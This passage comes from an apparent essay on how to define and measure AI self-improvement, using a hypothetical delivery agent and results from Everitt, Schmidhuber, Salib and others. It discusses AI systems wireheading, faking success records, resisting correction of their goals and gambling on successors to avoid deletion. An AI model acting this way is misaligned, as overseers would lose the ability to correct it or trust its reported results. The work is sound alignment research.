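Goal-achievement corresponds to a single term in this sum, because it measures only V(π, μ) in one environment with one goal. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had a very high V for chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

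The same problem applies to the delivery agent. Suppose, generously, that a 20-bit program could describe the courier firm's whole operation, and let V be the share of parcels that arrive on time. Raising that share from 0.60 to 0.85 would add 0.25 × 2^(−20), or about 0.00000024, to the agent's universal intelligence. Losing a hundredth of the available reward in a single 5-bit environment, such as a coin-guessing game, would subtract about 0.0003, more than a thousand times as much. The agent's universal intelligence could therefore fall even if it had greatly improved the firm's deliveries.

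So a lot depends on the weights. Legg and Hutter defend them by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that an intelligent agent will reason this way, so a good measure should reward it on average for doing so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal. Even someone who accepts the razor as a rule for choosing between explanations might doubt that it determines how much each task should matter, and a courier firm has no reason to care more about simple tasks than about its own. In addition, no program can calculate K exactly, so the formula defines capability without providing a test for it. The ranking of agents can also depend on which programming language the descriptions use.

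One way around the problem is to choose weights that suit the purpose. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) defines "pragmatic general intelligence" relative to a chosen distribution over goals and environments, on the grounds that humans and practical AI systems are partly general and partly specialised. The courier firm could spread the weight over a few hundred logistics tasks. If it put all the weight on its own deliveries, the measure would become goal-achievement. Goal-achievement and capability are therefore two ends of a scale, and anyone who uses a measure between them has to say which goals it covers and how much weight each one gets.

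In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) starts with something close to goal-achievement, the power to steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue had this power over chessboards. He then moves toward capability by saying that intelligence also requires this power to work across many domains and use computation efficiently. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out, since nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. For self-improvement, efficiency seems worth keeping, because extra servers alone should not count as a gain.

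### Which abilities a system has reason to improve

Turchin argues that an AI would improve its ability to reach its own goal rather than its general intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to solve any class of problem, but a system with a utility function gains utility from solving only some of them. In his example, an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paper clips would develop the abilities that lead to more paper clips and neglect those needed for writing verse. It would measure its progress by paper clips, or by milestones on the way to them, and would treat an intelligence test score as only an approximation.

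Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, and its utility is the number of paper clips. It will not learn to write verse if doing so adds nothing to the expected number of clips, because learning takes computing time that could go into making clips.

But Turchin concedes that the paper-clip AI might still prefer general intelligence, because it could be useful for tricking people or building machinery. Yudkowsky goes further and says that most possible preferences give an agent a reason to become more capable. For example, being smarter would help someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy civilisations or with giant cheesecakes. The standard argument for catastrophe that Salib summarises relies on the same premise.

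General capability is a better proxy for goal-achievement with some goals than with others. It is a good proxy when the goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, because that goal has no upper limit and pursuing it could involve metallurgy, finance, persuasion and many other skills. Delivering 1,000 parcels a day on time in one city is a much narrower goal. Many skills would contribute nothing to it, and the agent can't do better than 100%. In both cases, capability is valuable to the system because it helps achieve the goal, which is a reason to define improvement by goal-achievement and treat capability as one of its usual causes.

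The argument applies only to systems that choose their changes by expected utility. Many agents today modify themselves because an engineer told them to, and that engineer may well ask for general ability.

### Two changes to the delivery agent

Suppose the delivery agent scores 50 out of 100 on a test of general reasoning and delivers 60% of its parcels on time. It could make either of two changes to itself. In change A, it retrains its weights on logic puzzles and science problems. In change B, it retrains them on the firm's dispatch records and learns which streets jam at which hours, but the training overwrites a little of what it knew.

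| | Reasoning test | On-time delivery | Improvement by capability? | Improvement by goal-achievement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 50 to 80 | 60% to 60% | Yes | No |
| Change B | 50 to 45 | 60% to 85% | No | Yes |

Careful wording elsewhere in the definition won't remove this disagreement. Even under the exact definition from Moser and colleagues, A qualifies if the score J is the test result, and B qualifies if J is the on-time rate.

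Real systems show similar trade-offs. In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model, up to 30 hours to modify its own weights and scaffold. Each version that ran without errors took over the next round of work. In one run, they asked the system to get better at using knowledge. It first edited its scaffold, raising its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 82% to 85%. It then wrote 48 training examples and retrained on them, raising its accuracy to 88%. Over the same run, however, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. If knowledge was the goal, this resembles change B, but with a smaller gain and a larger loss.

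Another run looked more like change A. Qu and colleagues asked the system to get better at completing multi-step tasks with a computer's command line. On a benchmark of 89 such tasks, the number it solved within three tries rose only from 11 to 13. Its accuracy on competition mathematics, which they hadn't asked it to improve, rose from 53.3% to 70.0%. These are single runs and the mathematics test has only 30 problems, so the exact figures warrant some caution. Still, they show that the ability that improves most can differ from the one requested.

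### Reasons to measure capability

Capability has the practical advantage that an examiner can test it without knowing the system's goal. An observer who has to infer the goal from behaviour may get it wrong. If the delivery agent's goal is actually database entries that read "delivered on time", a rise in actual punctuality to 85% doesn't show that it has come closer to its goal, but a reasoning score of 80 is still evidence of what it can do. Goal-achievement also has no counterpart to capability evaluation, which *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes as a rapidly growing field with support from regulators and government funders.

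Capability also affects what the system could do if somebody redirected it. After change A, the firm could prompt the agent to check contracts or plan a warehouse, and it would probably do these jobs much better than before. A thief who copied its weights would probably also get better results when using them for other purposes. The on-time rate does not measure this broader improvement.

Goal-based definitions also run into difficulty when the goal is easy. An agent that already delivers 99% of parcels on time can gain at most one more percentage point, however radically it rewrites itself, so it could become extraordinarily capable without ever meeting the definition. Yudkowsky argues that if a program works on its own code for a week and can then invent powerful new technology, a definition that doesn't call this self-improvement is the wrong definition. The program in his example goes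 on to use its new abilities, presumably because they serve its goal, so a goal-based definition would probably include it. Such a definition would leave out a program that gained the same abilities but had no use for them. That seems right as a description of the program's progress toward its goal, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the program was safe.

The main weakness of defining self-improvement by capability is that there is no single quantity to measure. In the knowledge run, the system's science score fell by about 12 points while its mathematics score rose by about 13, so whether it became more capable overall depends on how much each test counts. Turchin gives a hypothetical case in which even one scale is not enough. One AI completes ten tasks out of ten at a difficulty of 100, while another completes nine out of ten at a difficulty of 110 and fails badly on the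 last. Their averages are almost the same, but the first would make a better driver and the second a better scientist, so deciding which is better requires a goal.

### Reasons to measure goal-achievement

Goal-achievement helps predict which changes a system will make. If the delivery agent chooses by expected utility, it would take change B, which adds 250 punctual parcels a day, over change A, which adds none. If the retraining for A kept the planner offline for a morning, making no change would be better than making A. Knowing that A adds 30 points to a reasoning test doesn't help predict these choices.

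It also keeps unused skill from counting as improvement. The gap between what a system can do and what it does can be wide, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to measure it. They define goal-directedness as:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance)

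A system's goal-directedness is 0 if it acts at random and 1 if it uses all its skills, even if its best isn't very good. Suppose random scheduling would deliver 20% of parcels on time and the delivery agent could deliver 80% by using all its skills. If it delivers 60%, its goal-directedness is (60 − 20) / (80 − 20), or about 0.67. It could gain 20 percentage points by using its existing skills more consistently. A measure of goal-achievement would show a large improvement, whereas a capability test might show no change.

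Capability can also rise without any gain in goal-achievement. Change A might raise what the agent *could* deliver on time from 80% to 100% while its goal-directedness fell from 0.67 to 0.5, leaving the on-time rate at 60%. In the working definition's phrase "ability to reach its goals", it seems better to take "ability" to mean how well the system can be expected to do with the habits and motivation it actually has. In ordinary English, it would also be fair to say that the agent's ability has increased here, but that reading would turn the definition into one of capability at a single task.

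Everitt and colleagues measured this gap by having eight language models stack virtual blocks whose heights the models could only measure with some error. To build the tallest possible two-block tower, a model should measure each block several times. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of one block, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it used that skill fully. Most models fell short of their simulated scores, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap is now. The method still works for newer models if the task can be split into parts that researchers can test separately.

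Without such a breakdown, poor performance is hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the capability. An on-time rate of 60% could come from an agent that schedules badly, one that can schedule well but is careless, or one that is pursuing something else. A drawback of using goal-achievement is that someone has to identify the goal before the measurement means anything.

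A skill that usually lies idle can still help the agent reach its goal. Suppose a flood closes half the city's roads on one day in a hundred. On those days the agent used to deliver 10% of its parcels on time, and after change A its better reasoning lets it deliver 50%. This raises the average over all days by 0.4 percentage points. The firm would have missed this gain if it had measured the 60% only in ordinary weeks. Goal-achievement should therefore be an expectation over the situations the system is likely to meet, including rare ones, which makes change A slightly better than it looked.

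A more serious problem is that a gain toward the goal now can damage the ability to make gains later. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* gives the example of an agent that learns by fitting curves to data and lets itself use more complicated curves whenever this raises its utility. If nothing limits the complexity, the agent may end up with curves flexible enough to fit any accident in the data, and it loses the guarantee that what it learns will hold for new cases. The paper proves that, for data drawn independently from a fixed source, this guarantee survives if and only if the range of patterns the agent could come to fit stays bounded.

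A delivery agent in this position might memorise the cause of every late parcel last year but fail to adapt when the council changed a one-way system. Measuring the on-time rate over a longer period would eventually reveal the problem, so this is mainly an argument against judging goal-achievement by short-term results. But a capability test could give an earlier warning to someone who has to decide today whether to keep a change.

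### Requiring both

Since each measure misses something, a definition could require a gain on both. Changes A and B would both fail this requirement. Moser and colleagues' definition allows it, because the scores need only have a strict order. J could be a pair of numbers, with one pair ranking above another only when both of its numbers are higher. The original agent, at (50, 60%), would then be neither better nor worse than the agent after change B, at (45, 85%).

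The mixed definition fits the cases that worry people most, in which a system becomes both better at pursuing its goal and more powerful in general. But it also implies that a courier firm's delivery agent hasn't improved if its on-time rate rises from 60% to 85% without a gain in general capability, which is odd. Engineers often improve a machine by removing abilities it doesn't need, so a definition that requires general capability to rise would exclude almost all specialisation.

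A weaker version requires a gain toward the goal and no loss of capability. This is close to what Qu and colleagues asked for, since they prompted the system to improve without losing its existing abilities. They report twelve runs without feedback from the benchmarks, four in which the system modified itself and eight in which a stronger model modified it. In all twelve, the final system scored lower than the original on at least one of four benchmarks. Some losses were small enough to be chance, such as a two-point drop on SimpleQA that was the only loss in the command-line run, but others were much too large for that. Taken literally, the weaker version would exclude all twelve runs, so it needs an allowance for small losses, and someone has to decide how large a loss is acceptable and on which tests.

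A rule for approving changes can provide some of what people want from a mixed definition. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proposes a rule that accepts a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the range of patterns the agent can fit below a cap, which depends on how much data the agent has. The cap protects the agent's ability to learn without requiring the agent to be good at everything or changing what "improvement" means.

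It seems best to define deep self-improvement by goal-achievement and to report any change in capability next to it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) recommends recording what a system gets worse at, because this separates capability that accumulates from capability that displaces something else. For change B, the record would read "on-time delivery up 25 points, general reasoning down 5". For change A, it would show a gain in capability, and a safety team might find A more alarming than B. The firm could still turn down change B because it expects to need the agent's general reasoning next year, while accepting that the change would have made the agent better at its job.

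## Fixing the goal when the change may alter it

Measuring improvement by how well a system reaches its goal works well while the goal stays the same. But a system that can rewrite its own code may also rewrite its goal, on purpose or by accident, and the easiest way to reach a goal is to replace it with one that has already been met.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. Its designer expects it to look for good moves, but it discovers a bug that lets it type commands as well as moves, and it sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. It now has the highest possible utility and no reason to play well. The delivery agent could do the same by rewriting its goal so that every day counts as a complete success. Its score would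 then rise from 60% to 100% even if the vans never left the depot.

### The old goal, the new goal and the intended goal

An observer could judge a change by the goal the system had before the change, the goal it has afterward, or the goal its makers intended.

There are two ways to apply the new goal, and neither works. The first is to score each version of the agent by its own goal. This gives the rise from 60% to 100%, but the two scores measure different things, so they can't be compared. The second is to score both versions by the new goal. This deals with the chess agent's trick, since the old version also scores 100% if every outcome counts as a success. But suppose a faulty rewrite gives the delivery agent the goal of keeping parcels in the depot. The old version kept none there and the new one keeps them all, so the rewrite counts as an enormous improvement. Almost any change of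 goal will count as an improvement this way, because the old version wasn't trying to reach the new goal.

The old goal gives the right answer in both cases, because fewer parcels arrive on time. So does the intended goal, as long as the agent's original goal matched the firm's. The two standards give different answers when the agent's goal is misaligned, as with the agent whose goal is database entries that read "delivered on time". The figures below are invented.

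| Change | By the old goal | By the new goal | By the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that aims at punctual delivery acquires the goal of keeping parcels in the depot | 60% to 0% | 0% to 100% | 60% to 0% |
| An agent that aims at "on time" entries learns to edit them and neglects the vans | 60% to 100% | 60% to 100% | 60% to 30% |
| Retraining gives that agent the goal of punctual delivery | 100% to 85% | 30% to 85% | 30% to 85% |

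The last row is a hard case for judging by the old goal. Everyone at the firm would welcome the retraining, yet by the old goal the agent got worse. That still seems right, because the firm has a better agent but one that is no better at reaching the goal it had. The firm should use the intended goal when deciding whether to keep a change. The definition of deep self-improvement needs the old goal, because it concerns the system's own goals and should help predict which changes the system would choose. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about prediction. An AI that could freely change itself probably would, but it would follow its own preferences and not ours, much as a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder.

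### Proving a rewrite by the current goal

The strictest version of the old-goal test is the proof that the Gödel machine must find before each rewrite. In Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), the machine begins with a program that has two parts. One part acts in the world, and the other searches for proofs. The machine also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, the cost of its actions, what it knows about its environment, its own initial code and its utility function. The search produces possible rewrites, each with an attempted proof, and the machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that:

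u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep running the present program)

Here u is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. A machine that keeps its present program also keeps searching for rewrites, so it has to prove that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. The proof must also account for later rewrites. If a change made the machine faster but allowed a disastrous change next year, the expected total would be lower and the proof would fail.

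The machine can rewrite even its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. A delivery agent built this way could adopt the goal "every day is a success" only if it proved that the change would make more parcels arrive on time. Since that is false, sound axioms would never yield the proof.

This safeguard makes the machine reject every change it can't prove is an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and a real machine would also run out of time to search for proofs. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. That reply seems hasty, since engineers routinely keep changes because they did well in tests, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is hard to imagine axioms that would let a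 delivery agent prove how retraining its weights will affect punctuality in a real city.

The test also protects a goal only as written. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is to maximize that number, the robot can increase it directly and stop playing. Its goal never changes, and by that goal it has improved. Omohundro's remedy is to define utility by what should happen in the world, so that only games actually won count.

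### Which agents keep their goals

Omohundro argued that most goal-seeking systems would protect their utility functions without anyone requiring a proof. An agent that loves books has a strong reason not to become one that burns them, because its future self would then work against what it now values. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalized this argument by proving that an agent will not modify its utility function if it judges the future by its current one and changes itself only for a strict gain.

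Everitt and colleagues showed that much depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. (In a parallel model, it chooses its next policy, the rule that selects its actions.) Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, so a unit of utility one step later is worth γ now.

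For the delivery agent, let each step be a day and let utility be the share of parcels that arrive on time. If γ is 0.9, delivering every parcel on time forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and staying at the current 60% is worth 6. The agent considers setting its utility to 1 for all outcomes. Suppose today's deliveries would go ahead as usual, but from tomorrow the agent would have no reason to try and would deliver only 10% of its parcels on time.

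| Agent | How it scores future days | Whose behaviour it expects | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | Its present or future self's | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal | Its present self's | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal | Its changed future self's | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the swap because it will be fully satisfied afterwards. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep enjoying its utility, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent uses the right goal but wrongly assumes that it will keep behaving as it does now. It sees no difference between the options, so it might make the swap by accident. Only the realistic agent foresees that its future self would stop trying. It expects 0.6 today and 0.9 × 0.1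 × 10 = 0.9 from all later days combined, and it keeps its goal.

The theorem about realistic agents covers every optimal policy, whereas the 2011 result showed only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function, in all the situations it actually reaches. The proof proceeds one step at a time. If a new policy would do worse than the old one after some observation, adopting it has a lower expected utility than keeping the old one, because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that saves computing time without changing behaviour.

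Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the initial utility function and assume that it captures what the designers want, so the old goal and the intended goal are the same. They admit that this makes it nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent becomes dangerous because it will resist their attempts to correct its goal. It would refuse the retraining in the last row of the first table.

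A system can judge changes by its old goal and still change that goal. Omohundro lists three cases in which an agent could serve its present goal by altering it. Two are obscure. An agent might have a utility function that refers to its own stored contents, or it might save space by deleting a part of the function it never expects to use. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more plausible. An agent in a conflict could give itself a real preference for retaliation, even when retaliating would harm the agent itself, and reveal this preference to deter its opponent. Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper he wrote with Yampolskiy and the economist James Miller that extends the idea to bargaining, promises, threats and blackmail.

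Suppose a gang threatens to block the delivery agent's roads unless it pays them. The agent could rewrite its goal so that paying a ransom counts as worse than delivering nothing, and let the gang inspect the code. If the gang then gives up, more parcels arrive on time, and the change was an improvement by the old goal. If the gang blocks the roads anyway, the agent will still refuse to pay, and many parcels may not be delivered. We can use the old goal to judge such a change like any other, by its expected effect on punctuality.

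### Small errors over many rewrites

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the rest of the model and asked what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect. They considered four imperfections:

- **Imperfect optimisation.** The agent may choose an action whose expected utility falls short of the best available by up to ε.
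- **An inaccurate goal.** Its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε at any step.
- **Inaccurate beliefs.** The probabilities it gives to what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε.
- **Impatience.** It discounts the future more heavily than it should.

With imperfect optimisation, the value that the agent can be losing by step *t* is at most:

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

At the outset, the agent's plans are within ε of the best. Because of discounting, a loss of size δ that begins at step *t* counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ from the standpoint of step 1. The agent can therefore accept a loss at step *t* as large as ε / γ^(t−1). This limit grows exponentially with *t* until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could have achieved.

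With γ = 0.9 again, the most the agent can achieve is 10. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. An agent that discounts more heavily can deteriorate sooner. With γ = 0.5, the most it can achieve is 2, and it could be losing all of that by step 9.

Self-modification makes this possible. An agent that can't modify itself and stays within ε of the best in every situation never loses more than ε. But an agent that can choose its future policy might adopt one that is fine for a month and then terrible, because the terrible part hardly counts when it makes the choice. By the time that part arrives, the agent has already replaced the careful policy that could have avoided it.

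The other three imperfections do not get worse in this way. With the same figures, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 from an inaccurate goal and at most about 1.65 from inaccurate beliefs. These bounds are larger than the initial loss from imperfect optimisation, but they are the same at every step. An agent that optimises perfectly will never adopt a policy that is worse in its own slightly mistaken judgement, so its mistakes do not compound.

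These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. They model an agent that can make any modification at any step, runs for ever and has no human to correct it. The modifications have no direct effect on its surroundings, and the boundary between the agent and the world is sharp. A courier firm has good reason to check its agent every week, because the assumption that no human corrects it would then no longer hold. If people themselves cared less about later deliveries, the total loss would never exceed ε by their own standard. The problem arises when the firm cares equally about every year but the agent discounts later ones, quite likely because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

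Exponential deterioration also affects what "old goal" should mean after many rewrites. Suppose the delivery agent counts a parcel as on time if it arrives within the promised hour, and each rewrite accidentally allows one more minute. Each rewrite makes hardly any difference by the previous version's standard, but after 120 rewrites the agent counts parcels that arrive two hours late as on time. Anyone assessing a series of changes should therefore check each step and also judge the whole series by the goal from its start.

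### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

An agent that judges changes by its present goal has a reason to avoid any change that might alter that goal unpredictably. Salib uses this point to dispute the standard argument that a capable AI would improve itself. People worry about building AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to align it, meaning how to make sure it pursues the goals they want. An AI faces the same problem when it considers building a more capable successor or making itself more capable.

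He rules out the easy solutions one by one. An AI that makes paper clips might build a more capable AI to collect steel for it. The new system might then start to dismantle the old one's hardware, which is also made of steel. To prevent this, the old AI should give its successor the same goal. But if that goal is "maximise the paper clips that *I* make", a successor with a copy of it would compete with the old AI for metal. The old AI could avoid this by having both systems share a single objective function, the formula that scores a system during training, or by retraining itself so that there is only one system.

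Even that may fail, because the goal a system learns can differ from the objective that trained it. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips, which it did by bending wire, might come to value bending. If it trained a successor on the same objective, that successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would be an improvement by the formula but a failure by the first AI's actual goal. The first AI couldn't simply copy that goal into its successor either, because the goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how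 to read reliably.

Whether an AI would hold back therefore depends on when it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk in doing so and to align the result. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest. If so, AI would reach roughly human level, see the danger and prefer to wait until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress would then level off for a time, at least if the AIs could decide. Claude models already help Anthropic to build their successors, but people decide whether that work goes ahead.

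When a shorter version of the paper appeared online, several readers replied that many improvements carry little risk of this kind. An AI could run on faster processors, acquire more memory or make temporary copies of itself that expire when they finish a task. It might also find a faster algorithm and prove that it gives the same results. In the paper, Salib had suggested that many copies might together behave in ways that no single copy intended, and that a mind running enormously faster might develop different priorities. But he called better hardware a relatively limited and low-risk form of self-improvement.

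In the online discussion, where he writes as petersalib, he limited his claim to improvements that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in the system's goals. A modest increase in processor speed probably isn't one of them. He suspected that the safer improvements were also less likely to transform what a system can do. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it covers fewer improvements. An AI could improve a great deal through speed, memory and proven algorithms before it needed a change that might alter its goal.

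Another reply to Salib's argument was that the obstacle may stop safe AIs rather than dangerous ones. If a simple goal is easier to preserve than a complicated one, an AI that wants only paper clips could improve itself with confidence, while one that shares human values in all their detail would have to be more careful.

### How much risk of drift is worth taking

Goal drift is an unplanned change in a system's goal caused by a change to the system. Salib's argument may suggest that an AI should refuse any change with a risk of drift, but an agent that maximises expected utility would compare the risk with the gain. Suppose the delivery agent can make a rewrite that will raise its on-time rate from 60% to 90% if its goal survives. If the goal drifts, the new version will pursue something else and only 10% of parcels will arrive on time. Let *p* be the probability of drift. By the old goal,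 the expected on-time rate after the rewrite is:

0.9 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1 × *p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*

This is higher than 0.6 only if *p* is below 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. With a 20% chance of drift, the agent can expect 740 punctual parcels a day instead of 600, so it should make the change. With a 50% chance, it can expect only 500, so it should not make the change. Even a Gödel machine could accept the change in the first case, because it has to prove only that expected utility will rise, not that the goal is certain to survive.

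The other standards can lead to different decisions. If the agent scored each version by that version's own goal, drift wouldn't matter, because the new version might be excellent at achieving its new goal. Under the intended goal, the threshold is also 37.5% if the agent and the firm share the goal of punctual delivery. If the agent's goal is only to have "on time" entries in the database, some kinds of drift might help the firm.

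The threshold depends on the stakes. In general, if the on-time rate is *b* now, *g* after a successful rewrite and *d* after drift, the rewrite pays when:

*p* < (*g* − *b*) / (*g* − *d*)

For a rewrite that would raise the rate only from 60% to 65%, with 10% after drift as before, the threshold is 5/55, or about 9%. A cautious agent would therefore turn down many small but risky changes and might still accept a large one. The threshold also depends on what happens without the rewrite. If the agent expects the firm to replace it with a cheaper system that delivers 20% on time, *b* is 20%, and the earlier rewrite is worth making at any risk of drift below 87.5%. Some replies to Salib argued, without numbers, that an AI facing deletion or strong competitors might reasonably gamble on an imperfectly aligned successor.

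It also matters whether anyone can undo the change. One reader suggested that the AI could keep a backup and restore it if something went wrong. Salib answered that a successor with a different goal would not want to go back, because it would protect its new goal just as its predecessor protected the old one. But the firm could make the decision instead. Suppose it holds the backup, notices the drift after one day and restores the old version. Drift then lowers the average over 100 days from 60% to only 59.5%, and the rewrite is worth trying as long as the risk of drift is below about 98%. This assumes that the firm notices the drift and that the new version can't stop the firm from restoring the old one. Both assumptions become less safe as the agent becomes more capable.

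The working definition depends on results, so an agent that accepts a 20% risk of goal drift and then drifts has not improved itself, even though the rewrite was a sensible bet given what it knew.

### Goals that are meant to develop

Holding a system to its old goal may seem too rigid. People revise their goals as they learn, and most of us wouldn't want to be bound by what we wanted at fifteen. An AI might also need to refine its goal if its makers described it badly.

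One proposal is to write the revision into the goal itself. The system would aim to achieve some good result, improve its own goal in keeping with the spirit of the present version, and then pursue the improved version, which would contain the same instruction. The hope is that this sequence of goals converges, so that later versions are almost identical. A snowflake curve converges in a similar way. Each step adds smaller triangles to the sides of the shape, so the outline changes a great deal at first but hardly at all by the hundredth step.

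This fits the old-goal standard quite well, because a system that revises its goal by a rule in the original goal is still following that goal. Only a revision that broke the rule would be drift. However, it is hard to know where the sequence of revisions will end up. Even if the mathematics works out, it would be reassuring only once a system had already revised its goal many times. It gives no reason to think that the early revisions, starting from ordinary human values, will lead to anything we would recognise. Making each revision smaller than the last is not enough to limit the total change. Changes of size 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 2, but changes of size 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any limit. It seems safer to cap the total distance from the starting point. For example, the courier firm might let its agent adjust what counts as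 "on time" for different customers, but never by more than 15 minutes from the promised time.

A related problem arises when a system is still learning what its goal is. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* considers a drone that has to deliver a package to a customer who may be at home or at work. The drone gives equal weight to a utility function that rewards delivery to the home and one that rewards delivery to the workplace, and it can check where the customer is at a small loss of utility. Say a correct delivery is worth 1 and the loss from checking is 0.05. If the drone judges by its current equal mixture, delivering to either place is worth 0.5. Checking first is worth only 0.45, because the mixture still gives half credit wherever the package goes, so the drone delivers without checking.

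The post contrasts this with a rule that Daniel Dewey set out in 2011, under which an agent scores each possible future by the weights it would hold in that future. The drone would then expect 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 from finding out. Judging by what looks like a new goal is safe in this case because the drone can't choose what it will learn about the customer. The rule for learning stays fixed, and it is reasonable to treat that rule as part of the old goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that otherwise, a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns will have reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

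### Systems with no single goal

All of this assumes that there is a goal to hold fixed. A short essay called *self-improvement-executors are not goal-maximizers* denies that trained agents have one in the required sense. Training by reward gives a system habits that achieve a certain result in the training environment. Describing the system as maximising that result is a simplification that makes it easier to understand. The essay applies this to self-improvement. Suppose someone wants a system that schedules deliveries, a second that builds such schedulers, and a third that builds the builders. Someone has to train the third system in the particular habits that lead it to make a good builder, because telling it to get parcels delivered isn't enough.

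In training, the goals "open chests" and "collect keys" fit the behaviour of the key-collecting AI equally well. If it had retrained itself at that point and become faster at finding keys but clumsier with locks, there might have been no fact about which goal it had before the change, and so about whether it had improved. Several goals may likewise fit a language-model agent's behaviour. A formal agent such as Schmidhuber's avoids this problem because its utility function is written in its axioms.

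The objection also weakens Salib's argument. A system made up of habits might have no goal it would try to protect. It could retrain itself because it was instructed to, or because similar actions earned reward in the past, without considering what its successor will want. If most AIs declined to build successors for fear of losing their goals, the AIs that didn't consider the risk would be the ones building successors.

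The definition can still be useful despite this objection, because many agents behave consistently enough in their normal work for a goal to summarise their behaviour well. If the delivery agent keeps choosing punctual routes when fuel prices rise, when a van breaks down and when nobody is checking, then "punctual delivery" predicts its behaviour well, regardless of what happens in its weights. Before the change, an observer can write down that description and the situations it covers, then measure both versions of the agent against it.

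When behaviour depends heavily on the instructions, the description of the goal has to include them. Suppose an agent favours punctuality under one prompt and saves fuel under another, and retraining makes it better at being punctual but worse at saving fuel. An observer could say that it got better at punctual delivery when prompted for it, but saying only that the agent improved or got worse would be misleading. If its behaviour is so inconsistent that no such description predicts it, the definition does not apply, and a capability test is a less misleading measure.

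## Deciding whether gains toward arbitrary or harmful goals count

If we judge a change by the goal a system had beforehand, a system with a terrible goal can improve as much as one with a good goal. Some people accept this, while others think it misuses the word "improvement". The common remark that self-improvement serves "arbitrary goals" causes part of the confusion because it can mean two things.

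The definition can count any change that helps the system reach its goal better than the old version did, whatever that goal is. It can also be read more strictly, so that a change must make the system better at any goal someone might give it, or at least at most of them. The delivery agent's retraining on dispatch records, which made it more punctual but slightly worse at general reasoning, counts in the first sense, though it would make the agent worse at many other goals.

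### Three views of what counts

The neutral view counts every gain toward the system's own goal, however bad that goal is. Turchin's definition of self-improving implies this view because it leaves the goal R open. Omohundro's test, a gain in the system's own expected utility, is also neutral, and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), a paper on the goals AI systems adopt as means to other ends, treats it as the standard usage.

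Warnings about misaligned AI rely on the neutral view. The usual warning is that an AI with a goal people would hate might improve itself until nobody could stop it. If "improve" meant "become better for people", the warning would make no sense. Replacing "improve" with "become more effective" would not avoid the neutral view, because "effective" would need the same definition in terms of the system's goal.

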